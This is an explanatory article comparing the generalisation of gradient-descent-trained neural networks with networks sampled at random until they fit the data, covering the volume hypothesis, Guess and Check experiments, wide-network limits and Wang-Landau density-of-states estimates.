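# Whether gradient descent generalises better than random sampling of wide networks that fit the data

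## Two ways to pick a network that fits the data

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction, such as a label, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Fitting a network means choosing weights that make its predictions match a set of labelled examples, called the training data. The network's training error is the fraction of these examples that it labels wrongly. Its test error is the same fraction for examples that were not used to choose the weights, which estimates how often it would be wrong on new data. A network with low test error generalises well.

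Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so many different weight settings bring the training error to zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find settings that generalise well. Researchers disagree about how much of that success is due to gradient descent, and how much they would still get by picking a network at random from all those that fit the data.

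Older statistical thinking gives little reason to expect a network with thirty weights per training example to generalise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) illustrates the worry with points scattered around a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree eight passes closer to the points than a cubic does, but it predicts new points worse because it also fits the noise. This is overfitting, and a network with so many weights seems especially prone to it.

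In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 small training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. Without data augmentation or any penalty on large weights, the network fitted every training image and labelled 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again, the network still fitted every training image, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes achieves. The network's size therefore does not prevent it from memorising random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that gradient descent found this fit to the random labels, so gradient descent is not confined to a small, simple subset of the functions the network can express.

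Random labels make a different learning problem, because they contain no pattern to learn. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) kept the true labels and still produced a network that generalised badly. They trained two networks on photographs of house numbers, with the same architecture and starting weights. They trained the first normally, and for the second they added a term to the objective that rewarded wrong answers on a further set of images. Both networks fitted all the training data, but the first labelled 97.1% of the test images correctly and the second 28.2%. Fitting the training data therefore does not determine how a network labels new images. Gradient descent found the bad network only because of the added term, which leaves open why ordinary training does not produce such networks.

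### Gradient descent and guessing

Gradient descent works on a loss, a smooth measure of how badly the predictions match the training labels. (The training error itself is no use for this, since a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count of mistakes where it was.) Starting from random weights θ, the method computes the slope of the loss L with respect to every weight and takes a small step downhill:

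new θ = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size and ∇L is the vector of slopes. The method repeats the step until the loss is low. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but adds some noise. Below, "trained network" means a network produced by either version or a close variant.

Gradient descent reaches some fitting networks more than others, even though its formula doesn't involve new data. This tendency is its implicit bias. The clearest case is linear regression with more weights than examples, where infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Vardi notes that gradient descent with very small steps ends at the one nearest its starting point. This happens because each slope vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction perpendicular to all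 of those inputs, and only such a move could lead from one fitting vector to another. Nobody has an equally complete description for deep networks with non-linear units.

Guess and Check (G&C) uses no gradients. It draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, the prior, and checks whether the resulting network fits the training data. If it doesn't, G&C discards the network and draws all the weights again. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported that G&C achieved test accuracy comparable to gradient descent's on small problems. A sampled network is one obtained by G&C or by a method that approximates it.

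Sampling involves no optimiser, so whatever a sampled network gets right on new data must come from the training data and the architectural bias, which is the tendency of randomly drawn weights to produce some functions far more often than others. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) traces one source of this bias to redundancy. If the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any values without changing the function. A function that needs few units can therefore be produced by far more weight settings than one that needs every unit.

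G&C also has an exact description in terms of probability. Let F be the set of weight settings that fit the data, p its probability under the prior, and A any other set of weight settings. The first fitting draw may come after zero failures, one failure, two failures and so on, so the probability that it lands in A is

P(A and F) · (1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = P(A and F) / p = P(A | F).

So G&C returns one draw from the posterior, which is the prior conditioned on fitting the data. Any other method of sampling the same posterior can replace G&C when guessing takes too long.

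### What the volume hypothesis claims

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, give the hypothesis behind the guessing experiments a precise form. They define the volume of a set of weight settings as its probability under the prior conditioned on fitting. The volume hypothesis is then that settings which generalise well have much greater volume than settings which do not. With a threshold ε for an acceptable test error, it reads

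P(test error < ε | F) ≫ P(test error ≥ ε | F).

Under the hypothesis, a network can fit the training data and still generalise badly, but such networks are rare among those that fit. In slides on their experiments, Chiang and colleagues report that a network with more than 10,000 weights can fit its few training examples and misclassify all 10,000 test examples.

"Volume" always means volume under a chosen prior. Buzaglo and colleagues note that a uniform distribution over an unbounded set of weights does not exist, so every experimenter has to choose something else, such as a box, a sphere or a Gaussian. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found that the region around a network where behaviour stays similar can have infinite geometric volume. In one example, several pixels were blank in every validation image, so the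 weights attached to those pixels could grow without limit and not affect the network's behaviour on those images. Whether the hypothesis holds can therefore depend on the prior.

Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the labels, and nobody would expect it to hold for random ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that generalising well is not a property of the training set alone, because it also depends on the test data. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to express simple functions, and treat the large volume of good networks as a consequence. The objection seems fair, and it helps to read the hypothesis as a claim that a given architecture and prior happen to suit the regularities in natural data.

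Some authors use the same name for other claims. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses it for a claim about the size of individual low-loss regions. A minimum twice as flat in each of N directions has 2 to the power N times the volume, so it is easier for any optimiser to find. Many small regions could still have more total volume than the large one, and the total is what matters for G&C. In Scherlis and Belrose's version, training reaches low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their volume.

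Alexander and colleagues define the volume hypothesis without reference to gradient descent, so it can be true even if gradient descent generalises better than random sampling. Suppose nearly all sampled networks had a test error of around 10% and nearly all trained networks had one of around 2%. With ε at 15%, the volume hypothesis would still be true.

### The cost of guessing

If a randomly drawn network fits the training data with probability p, Guess and Check (G&C) needs 1/p draws on average. Peleg and Hein (2024) use a coin flip as the baseline for p in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. With two classes, a random function matches each training label with probability 1/2, so it matches all n labels with probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten equally likely classes, that probability is 1/10ⁿ.

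| Training examples | Classes | Expected draws at chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | about 65,000 |
| 32 | 2 | about 4.3 billion |
| 30 | 10 | 10³⁰ |
| 600 | 10 | 10⁶⁰⁰ |

These figures are for a single network, and an experiment needs many. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 sampled networks for some of their comparisons on 16 images, which would take about 130 million draws at the coin-flip rate. The networks were very large for so little data, with up to 43,746 weights, but the number of draws needed per network in this calculation depends on the number of labels, not the number of weights.

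Random networks can fit the data either more or less often than coin flips would. Many give the same answer to every input, so they can do worse than a coin on a handful of balanced examples. On easy problems they do far better. Peleg and Hein's main experiments stop at 32 examples, but in an appendix they ran G&C on 128 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. Coin flips would have needed about 3 × 10³⁸ draws, more than any computer could carry out, so random networks must agree with those labels far more often than chance. This is some evidence that the architecture has a bias that suits the task.

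Scherlis and Belrose estimate a chance of about one in 10 to the power of 360 million that a randomly drawn network behaves almost exactly like one particular trained language model with 31 million weights. The chance of drawing any network that fits that model's training data could be far greater, since many other networks may fit it too.

Guessing takes so much computation that experimenters who use it keep to two classes and a few dozen examples. Pakman and colleagues reached ten classes and 600 examples by replacing guessing with a guided random walk through weight space. The walk estimates the density of states, meaning how much of that space has a given training accuracy and a given test accuracy. Other researchers sample from the posterior approximately, or calculate it for infinitely wide networks, for which formulas exist. Others alter the optimiser to see whether generalisation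 suffers, or prove theorems about what G&C would return on problems too large to run it on.

### One network or an average of many

These substitutes do not all measure the same thing. G&C delivers one network. Bayesian statistics normally recommends averaging the predictions of all networks, weighted by their posterior probability, and the average can be much better than its members. Take three networks that each mislabel a different one of three test images. Each has a test error of one third, while a majority vote among them makes no mistakes. For numerical predictions the gain has an exact size. If f(x) is the prediction of a randomly drawn network and y the correct value, then

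average of (f(x) − y)² = (average of f(x) − y)² + variance of f(x).

The left side is the expected squared error of a single sampled network. The first term on the right is the squared error of the averaged prediction, which is smaller by the variance of the sampled networks' predictions.

Asking whether gradient descent generalises better than random sampling means comparing one trained network with one sampled network of the same architecture, both fitting the same training data. Experimenters repeat each procedure many times and average the test errors, which estimates the left-hand side of the equation. Averaging the predictions before measuring the error would give sampling an advantage that G&C does not have. A Bayesian average that matches or beats a trained network is therefore weak evidence that a typical sampled network would do the same.

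The posterior can also vary in how strictly it demands a fit. G&C sets a hard limit: a network whose training error is zero, or whose training loss is below a threshold, stays in with its prior probability, and every other network is out. The common alternative is a soft weighting,

posterior density ∝ prior density · exp(−L(θ) / T),

in which the temperature T controls how heavily a high loss L counts against a network. Scherlis and Belrose describe the case T = 1, which is ordinary Bayesian inference when the loss is a negative log-likelihood. A high temperature admits networks that fit poorly. If L simply counts training mistakes, lowering T towards zero recovers the hard limit at zero error.

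With the usual classification loss, however, a low temperature favours networks with more confident outputs, even among those that already make no mistakes. In the networks that Peleg and Hein study, multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive constant changes the confidence of the outputs, and therefore the loss, but not the predicted labels. So a limit on error and a limit on loss may select different networks from the same prior.

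### What a very wide random network looks like

The width of a layer is its number of units, and the depth of a network is its number of layers. Any prior over weights has to account for width, because each unit adds up its inputs multiplied by random weights, and with weights of fixed size this sum grows as the previous layer gets wider. Kaiming scaling, a standard choice both for starting gradient descent and for G&C priors, corrects for this by shrinking each weight in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs to the layer. The variance of a sum of m independent terms is m times the variance of one term, and the scaling divides each term's variance by m, so the variance of the sum does not depend on m.

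The same scaling leads to a simple limit. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units and output

f(x) = (1/√m) · (v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) + … + vₘφ(wₘ·x)),

where wⱼ holds the weights into unit j, φ is the unit's non-linear response, and vⱼ is its outgoing weight before scaling, with mean zero. Draw everything independently from the prior. For a fixed input x, the terms in the sum are then independent random numbers with the same distribution and mean zero. By the central limit theorem, their sum divided by √m approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as m grows. The argument works for several inputs at once, so the outputs on any list of inputs become jointly Gaussian. The covariance between the outputs on x and x′ is

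K(x, x′) = (variance of v) · average over w of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′).

This function K is called the kernel, and the limit is called the Gaussian process limit. Deeper networks also have such a limit, and Alexander and colleagues rely on it to analyse very wide networks.

The architecture and the prior fix the kernel before anyone has seen a label. Conditioning on data then takes a transparent form. Suppose an infinitely wide network must output y on a single training input x. Its output on a test input x′ is still Gaussian, with

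mean = y · K(x′, x) / K(x, x)

variance = K(x′, x′) − K(x′, x)² / K(x, x).

The training example affects the prediction at the test input x′ only through K(x′, x). If K(x′, x) is zero, a sampled network predicts at x′ as if there were no training data. This happens whenever the two inputs are perpendicular if φ is the identity and the first layer uses Kaiming scaling, because K(x, x′) is then proportional to x·x′. The variance also matters to the comparison with gradient descent, because a single sampled network's prediction varies randomly around the mean that a Bayesian average gives, and this variation remains even at infinite width. These results depend on the factor 1/√m. Under mean-field scaling, which divides by m and so makes the output an average over hidden units, conditioning on data can change the hidden layer even at infinite width.

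## Drawing random networks until one fits

Two groups ran G&C literally, on a few training images at a time. Chiang and colleagues concluded that sampled networks generalise about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison a year later and traced this result to the initial weights used for gradient descent. With a more standard initialisation, trained networks made about a fifth as many mistakes as sampled ones.

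### The first guessing experiments

Chiang and colleagues used G&C to test the volume hypothesis, their explanation for why larger networks tend to perform better. They proposed it as an alternative to the usual explanation, which is that gradient descent avoids functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. A larger network can express more of these functions, so one might expect a random choice among fitting networks to get worse with size.

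Their network was LeNet, a small image classifier from 1998. It has two convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in the image, followed by three fully connected layers. It had to tell apart two classes of images from CIFAR-10 or MNIST (handwritten digits), given 2 to 32 training examples. For G&C, they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

The sampled networks did much better on new images than linear models. They also seemed to match networks trained by SGD, on both digits and photographs. Chiang and colleagues got similar results from a search method that improves the weights step by step without gradients. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

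The match with SGD appeared only when they compared networks with similar training losses, and they had to define the loss in an unusual way to do this. LeNet's units apply the ReLU, φ(z) = max{z, 0}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive constant c,

max{cz, 0} = c · max{z, 0},

so multiplying every weight in one layer by c multiplies the network's outputs by c. Let g(x) be the difference between the outputs for the two classes, so that the sign of g(x) gives the predicted class. If the label y is either 1 or −1, the standard classification loss on one example is

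log(1 + e^(−y·g(x))).

A network that labels every training example correctly has a positive y·g(x) on all of them. Scaling up any layer can then bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero without changing any prediction, so the ordinary loss is useless for ranking networks that already fit.

Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to a fixed overall size before computing the loss. They sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss and compared the trained networks with the sampled ones in each bin. All the networks had perfect training accuracy, but those with lower normalised loss did better on new images. Within a bin, trained and sampled networks did about equally well.

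Two methods can be equally good in every bin and still differ greatly overall, because

average accuracy = sum over bins of (share of networks in the bin) × (average accuracy in the bin).

In an invented case with two bins, networks with low normalised loss score 95% and networks with high normalised loss score 80%, whichever method produced them. If 90% of trained networks and 10% of sampled networks are in the low-loss bin, the trained networks average 93.5% and the sampled ones 81.5%. In their slides, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because most networks that G&C finds have higher losses.

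Comparing within bins is a reasonable way to test whether gradient descent has any advantage beyond reaching a lower normalised loss. But a tendency to reach a lower normalised loss is itself an implicit bias, which G&C lacks because it accepts any network with zero training error. The overall averages are the right measure for comparing a typical trained network with a typical sampled one.

### Why the starting weights matter

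Peleg and Hein reran the comparison with LeNet on the digits 0 and 7. The training set had eight images of each digit, and the test set had 2,008 images. They collected 2,000 trained and 2,000 sampled networks under each of several priors, and kept only networks with zero training error. Each SGD run started from weights drawn from the same prior that G&C used. It went through the training images 60 times in batches of two, with a fixed step size and no penalty on large weights.

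With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the trained networks averaged 83.6% on the test images and the sampled networks 82.8%. With Kaiming scaling, the trained networks' average rose to 96.3%, while the sampled networks' average stayed about the same. On the 2,008 test images, that is roughly 74 mistakes for a trained network and 345 for a sampled one.

(The near-tie under the first prior does not depend on loss bins, which sits oddly with the remark in the slides that SGD would do much better without them. Different training settings may account for this.)

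The scale of the starting weights affects SGD through the slope of the loss. Differentiating the loss with respect to g(x) gives a slope of size

1 / (1 + e^(y·g(x))),

which shrinks exponentially once the network labels an example correctly by a wide gap between its outputs.

| y·g(x) | Loss | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 30 | about 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻¹³ |

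Weights between −1 and 1 are large for a network of this size, and their effect multiplies from layer to layer. Peleg and Hein also tried weights between −0.2 and 0.2. Ignoring the biases, shrinking all five of LeNet's layers by a factor of five shrinks the outputs by 5⁵, or 3,125. An output gap of 300 under the wide prior becomes about 0.1 under the narrow one, and the slope goes from practically zero to nearly one half.

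Under the wide prior, the network's outputs are very large when SGD begins. As long as the network gets some training image badly wrong, the slope for that image is close to 1 and the weights move. Once every training image is on the correct side, the gaps are usually so large that the slopes almost vanish, and training effectively stops. Large weights in the other layers also make g(x) respond more strongly to each weight, by a factor of 5⁴, or 625, in the example above, but this is far too little to offset the exponential decrease in the slopes. Peleg and Hein tracked the size of the gradient during training and found that it became tiny as soon as the network fitted the data.

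With smaller starting weights, the loss is still substantial when the network first classifies every training image correctly. SGD then keeps widening the gaps, which moves the decision boundary (the inputs where the network switches from one class to the other) away from the training images. So Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared G&C with a version of SGD that stopped early.

The scale of the prior has no such effect on G&C. A uniform draw with Kaiming scaling is a draw between −1 and 1 with each layer multiplied by a positive constant. This multiplies both outputs of a ReLU network by the same positive number, so the larger output stays larger and the predicted label does not change. G&C only checks labels, so it accepts and rejects the same draws with either scale.

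That argument is exact only for networks without biases, which are constants that each unit adds to its sum. Peleg and Hein used LeNets with biases, and shrinking all the layers equally changes the balance between a bias and the signal from earlier layers. They also tried a Gaussian prior with Kaiming scaling, which differs in shape as well as scale. The sampled networks still had similar test accuracy under all the priors.

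SGD clearly does better than random sampling when both methods use Kaiming scaling. The original comparison also used the same prior for both methods, but that wide prior gave SGD a poor start, which led to the tie. The sampled networks are practically the same under either prior. Peleg and Hein found the same pattern with 4 and with 32 training images, with the harder pair of digits 3 and 5, and with two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, birds against ships and deer against trucks.

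### Starting gradient descent from a sampled network

If SGD's advantage comes from what it does after the network fits, it should also improve networks that G&C has already accepted. Peleg and Hein ran SGD from 500 networks, sampled with Kaiming scaling, that already labelled all 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 correctly. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, and almost every network improved.

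This is the most direct evidence in either study that gradient descent adds something. The architecture, training images and starting weights were the same before and after, and the training error stayed at zero. The loss still changed, because the outputs can move further apart even at zero error. The networks also ended up with about the same accuracies and normalised losses as networks trained from ordinary random weights, so starting from weights that already fitted the data gave SGD no benefit.

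Peleg and Hein infer that the networks SGD reaches occupy a small volume among all fitting networks. That follows fairly directly, since 2,000 random draws from the fitting networks average only about 83% accuracy. Whether it counts against the volume hypothesis depends on what test error is acceptable. An accuracy of 83% on two classes is far better than guessing, and these networks were found without an optimiser. But if the error must be as low as 4%, about what the trained networks achieve, the average suggests that good networks are a minority of the volume.

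Peleg and Hein also tested networks that SGD had barely trained. They started from a Kaiming initialisation and made one pass through 16 images in batches of two, which takes eight steps. The normalised losses of these networks covered about the same range as those of the sampled networks, so the two groups could be compared within bins. The trained networks still did better on new images, both within bins and on average. SGD's advantage here is therefore not fully explained by a tendency to reach low normalised loss, at least as they measure it.

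### Two ways to normalise the loss

The two groups also disagree about how to normalise the loss, and their choices lead to opposite conclusions about whether sampled networks get better with width. Chiang and colleagues divide g(x) by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so it grows in proportion to the weights, and scaling a layer up no longer lowers the loss.

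Peleg and Hein wanted a measure that reflects the function itself. They start from the geometric margin, the distance from an image x to the nearest point on the decision boundary. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, which is the fastest rate at which g can change as its input moves. At any point z on the decision boundary g(z) = 0, so

|g(x)| = |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L · (distance from x to z).

Dividing by L shows that |g(x)|/L is at most the distance to the boundary. A large ratio therefore guarantees that a small change to the image won't change the network's answer. Scaling up a layer multiplies g and L by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

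Computing L exactly for a neural network is hard. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so L is the steepest slope of g over all possible inputs. Peleg and Hein instead use the steepest slope at any of the training and test images. As they acknowledge, this can underestimate L, so their ratio no longer gives a guaranteed lower bound on the distance. The normalisation also uses the test images, though not their labels.

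The product of Frobenius norms is never smaller than L, but it can be much larger, and the excess tends to grow with width. Adding a layer of m units after a ReLU layer of the same width, with each new unit passing on a different one of its inputs, changes neither the function nor the distance from any image to the boundary. But the new layer has m weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its Frobenius norm is √m, and the normalised output shrinks by that factor. With 84 units, the width of LeNet's last hidden layer, it shrinks about ninefold.

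Widening a random network has a similar effect. Under Kaiming scaling, a layer with k units and m inputs has km weights, each with a variance proportional to 1/m. The sum of their squares is therefore proportional to k, and the Frobenius norm to √k. Doubling the width of LeNet's four hidden layers multiplies the product of the norms by about (√2)⁴ = 4, while the typical size of g(x) stays about the same. The normalised outputs therefore shrink to about a quarter of their size, and the normalised loss rises even if the wide networks classify images no differently from the narrow ones.

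Chiang and colleagues reported that sampled networks improve with width. Peleg and Hein confirmed this within a fixed bin of the Frobenius-normalised loss, but when they binned the same networks by their own Lipschitz-normalised loss, accuracy within a fixed bin fell with width. Some bins also contained no networks at certain widths, which made the comparison even harder.

The calculation above offers a likely explanation. Frobenius normalisation gives most wide networks higher losses, so a fixed low-loss bin contains only unusually good ones. Under Lipschitz normalisation, the losses of sampled networks fall slightly with width, so a fixed bin contains wide networks that are relatively poor for their width. In both cases, accuracy within the bin can change while the average over all sampled networks stays the same. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on average test accuracy,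 which needs no normalisation.

### Wider networks

Peleg and Hein shrank LeNet's layers in steps to test how width affects that average. Their narrowest version for MNIST had 269 weights and the full version 43,746. Even the narrowest networks were large enough to overfit, because they could fit any labelling of the training sets in the main experiments, which had at most 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10.

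They also tested a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, and a small ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. For each method, width and training set size, they collected 100 networks that fit the training data, and they repeated this with four different sets of training images.

Networks trained with SGD improved with width in all three architectures, both at telling the digits 0 and 7 apart and at telling birds from ships in CIFAR-10. Networks sampled with G&C stayed about the same, except for LeNet on CIFAR-10, which improved slightly up to a third of its full width and then levelled off. The gap between the two methods therefore grew with width.

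The probability that a random network fits the training data also stayed nearly constant as width increased. For LeNet on MNIST, it was about the same for a network with more than 160 times as many weights. Since accuracy stayed flat, the extra weights did not make a random fitting network worse. On these tasks, gradient descent therefore does not have to prevent overfitting in wide networks.

The Gaussian process limit gives a reason to expect this levelling off. The joint distribution of the network's outputs determines both the probability of matching the training labels and the average accuracy of the networks that match them. Under Kaiming scaling, both should therefore level off as that distribution approaches its limit. The same holds for weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 because, biases aside, the scale of a uniform prior does not affect the predicted labels. The limit does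 not explain why the curves are already nearly flat for a network with a few hundred weights.

SGD's improvement came with larger geometric margins. As the networks got wider, the Lipschitz-normalised loss fell sharply for trained networks but only slightly for sampled ones. This supports the idea that SGD in wide networks favours decision boundaries far from the training images, but it does not prove that the larger margins cause the higher accuracy.

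Narrow networks can also generalise well when SGD trains them on more data. Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest networks on 400 images. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and their test accuracy was much better than with a few dozen images. Narrow networks therefore have weight settings that generalise well, but SGD does not reach them from a small training set. Peleg and Hein ask whether another optimiser could find them. If so, some of the benefit of large networks would be due to how people currently train them.

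### Deeper networks

Depth had a different effect. Peleg and Hein took LeNet at a third of its full width and repeatedly removed its largest remaining layer until one convolutional and one fully connected layer were left. This reduced the MNIST network from 4,753 weights to 198. They ran similar tests on the multilayer perceptron and the ResNet.

Sampled networks did worse as depth increased. The performance of trained LeNets stayed level on the digits 0 and 7, so the gap widened with depth. On harder tasks, such as the digits 3 and 5 or the CIFAR-10 pairs, the trained networks also got worse. The geometric margins of both trained and sampled networks shrank as well.

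Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture, because it also appears without an optimiser. That seems right for the harder tasks. On the easy digits the optimiser matters too, since SGD offsets the decline seen with G&C.

The number of weights is unlikely to explain why sampled networks got worse with depth. They got worse as extra layers took LeNet from 198 to 4,753 weights, but not as extra units took it from 269 to 43,746. However, the depth experiment changed more than depth, because the removed layers differed in size and sometimes in type.

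Deeper networks also fitted the training data less often when drawn at random. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions, which overfit. But deeper random networks may instead give every image the same label more often, which would lower their chance of fitting without any increase in complexity. The fitting probability alone is consistent with both explanations, although greater complexity more easily explains the lower test accuracy of the networks that do fit.

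Whether depth helps or hurts G&C depends on the setting. Peleg and Hein point out that deep networks generalise very well when they have enough data, and they suspect the same would be true of sampled networks. Alexander and colleagues have since proved that depth helps G&C in a much simpler kind of model.

### Larger training sets

A method's average accuracy with two classes and a few dozen training images may poorly predict its accuracy with thousands of images. Chiang and colleagues left the question of whether the volume bias persists with large datasets to future work. They tried gradient-free search on larger training sets, but noted that those experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

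Peleg and Hein found the same trends in their one experiment with 128 images. Trained networks improved with width while sampled networks did not, and added depth hurt only the sampled networks. The results are therefore not confined to a few dozen examples. But that experiment used LeNet on the easy digits 0 and 7, and the results could differ on harder tasks.

Chiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the criticism of their starting weights, and no other group appears to have repeated both sets of experiments. Some later work on the same kind of prior is theoretical. For example, *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that sampled networks can generalise when a small network explains the data. For the tasks on which anyone has actually run G&C, Peleg and Hein's averages are the better guide to the gap between G&C and SGD, because they compared all the fitting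 networks from each method and started SGD from weights that let it finish training.

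## Measuring how much of weight space generalises

When a training set is too large for guessing, researchers find out what Guess and Check would return by estimating how many networks of each kind there are. Their method comes from statistical physics, where physicists face the same problem when they count the arrangements of atoms that have a given energy.

The quantity they estimate is the density of states. If every weight must be either −1 or 1, this is simply a count: g(A, Q) is the number of weight settings that label A training images and Q test images correctly. Suppose there are n training images and the prior gives every setting the same probability. G&C then returns a network with Q correct test answers with probability

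g(n, Q) / (sum of g(n, Q′) over all values Q′).

A constant factor in g cancels out of this fraction, so we can calculate the fraction from how common the different kinds of fitting network are relative to one another, without knowing how rare fitting networks are overall.

Counting weight settings one by one is impractical even for a tiny network. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single unit with 100 binary weights, which has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings. Counting them at one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years.

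### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The Wang-Landau algorithm, published in 2001, replaces independent draws with a random walk. Each step changes only a few weights, so the new network behaves much like the old one. If the current network labels 595 of 600 training images correctly, the walk has a reasonable chance of reaching one that labels 596 correctly.

The walk can therefore reach rare networks in stages. Suppose networks become ten times rarer with each additional image they classify correctly. Networks that classify 100 more images correctly are then 10¹⁰⁰ times rarer, and guessing will never find one. But at each stage the walk only has to make a move about ten times less likely than the move back.

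Left alone, the walk would still drift back to the common networks, since most changes lead there. An acceptance rule prevents this. If the current network has accuracies (A, Q) and the proposed one has (A′, Q′), the walk accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)).

The walk always accepts a move to a rarer kind of network and usually rejects a move to a much more common one. In the long run, this rule makes it visit each weight setting with a frequency proportional to 1/g(A, Q). There are g(A, Q) settings with accuracies A and Q, so its total time on them is proportional to g(A, Q) · 1/g(A, Q) = 1. The walk therefore spends the same share of its time on each pair of accuracies, or grid cell, however rare that pair is.

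The rule uses g, which is the very thing the algorithm is supposed to find. It therefore starts from an arbitrary estimate and corrects it along the way:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 in every cell and all visit counts to zero. Set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Propose flipping a few randomly chosen weights, compute the new accuracies, and accept or reject the change using the current estimate of g.
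3. Multiply the estimate for the cell that the walk is now in by f, and add one to that cell's visit count. After a rejection, this is the old cell again.
4. When the visit counts are nearly flat, for example when the lowest is above 80% of the average, reset them to zero and replace f with its square root.
5. Continue from step 2 until f is very close to 1.

Errors in the estimate correct themselves. If the estimate for one cell is too low compared with the others, the walk accepts moves into that cell too often, and each visit raises the estimate. With a large f, the walk finds the rough shape of g quickly, but each visit changes the estimate a lot, so f has to shrink. Pakman and colleagues stopped when the logarithm of f was at most 2⁻¹⁷, so that one more visit changed the estimate by less than 0.001%.

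Mele and colleagues used the algorithm to count networks by training error alone, which gives no information about generalisation. Pakman and colleagues also counted them by test accuracy. Their walk uses the test labels at every step, but this gives the sampled networks no unfair advantage, because the method counts all the networks in each cell and does not select any.

### Exchanging networks between walkers

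A single walk over a wide range of accuracies can take an extremely long time. In *A generic, hierarchical framework for massively parallel Wang-Landau sampling*, Vogel, Li and colleagues (2013) divide the range into overlapping windows and run one walker in each. Two walkers in neighbouring windows may occasionally swap networks if both networks lie in the overlap.

Say walker 1 has network x and estimate g₁, and walker 2 has network y and estimate g₂. Applying the acceptance rule to the pair gives a swap probability of

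min(1, g₁(x) · g₂(y) / (g₁(y) · g₂(x))),

where g₁(x) is walker 1's estimate for the cell that contains x. Without swaps, a walker might never leave one corner of weight space, because small changes that stay inside its window need not connect all the networks there. With swaps, a network can travel through the whole range and return to its first window in a different part of weight space.

Each walker's estimate of g has its own unknown constant factor, so Pakman and colleagues shifted the curves of log g up or down until they agreed as well as possible in the overlaps. In one case, four walkers covered test accuracies from 62% to 72%, each with a window about four points wide, half of which overlapped with the next walker's.

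They also restricted the counting to networks with at most five training mistakes and to a range of test accuracies about ten points wide. They used trial runs to choose a range that contained the peak. The restriction leaves about 600 cells, but the count would miss any second peak elsewhere. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours, nearly four weeks, because every proposal required labelling the training images and 10,000 test images again.

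### Binary networks with up to 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues used all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. Their training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images, divided equally among the classes. Their base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights. A deeper version has a second convolutional layer, which adds only 324 weights. A wider version has 128 hidden units and about twice as many weights as the base network.

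For sampled networks, they report the test accuracy at which the density of networks that fit the data is highest. The density falls so steeply on both sides that nearly every sampled network would have an accuracy close to this value.

Ordinary gradient descent can't train binary weights because it needs to change them by small amounts. Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous version of each weight, uses only its sign to make predictions, and applies the gradient steps to the continuous version. They combined it with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. They ran it both on the full training set at every step and on small batches, and they call the small-batch method SGD.

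For the base network on MNIST, full-batch training gave these results:

| Training images | Sampled accuracy | Trained accuracy | Gap in points | Sampled error ÷ trained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes as the training set grows. The gap in points did narrow between 30 and 600 images, for all three networks on both datasets and with either version of training. But this gap can't exceed the sampled networks' error rate, so it must be small once that rate is low. In the table above, sampled networks went from making 1.7 times as many mistakes as trained ones to 2.2 times as many.

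The ratio of error rates does not move in the same direction everywhere. Calculating it from the accuracies that Pakman and colleagues report gives the following changes between 30 and 600 images:

| Dataset and network | Against full-batch training | Against SGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 1.73 → 2.17 | 1.62 → 1.37 |
| MNIST, deeper | 1.57 → 1.87 | 1.31 → 1.36 |
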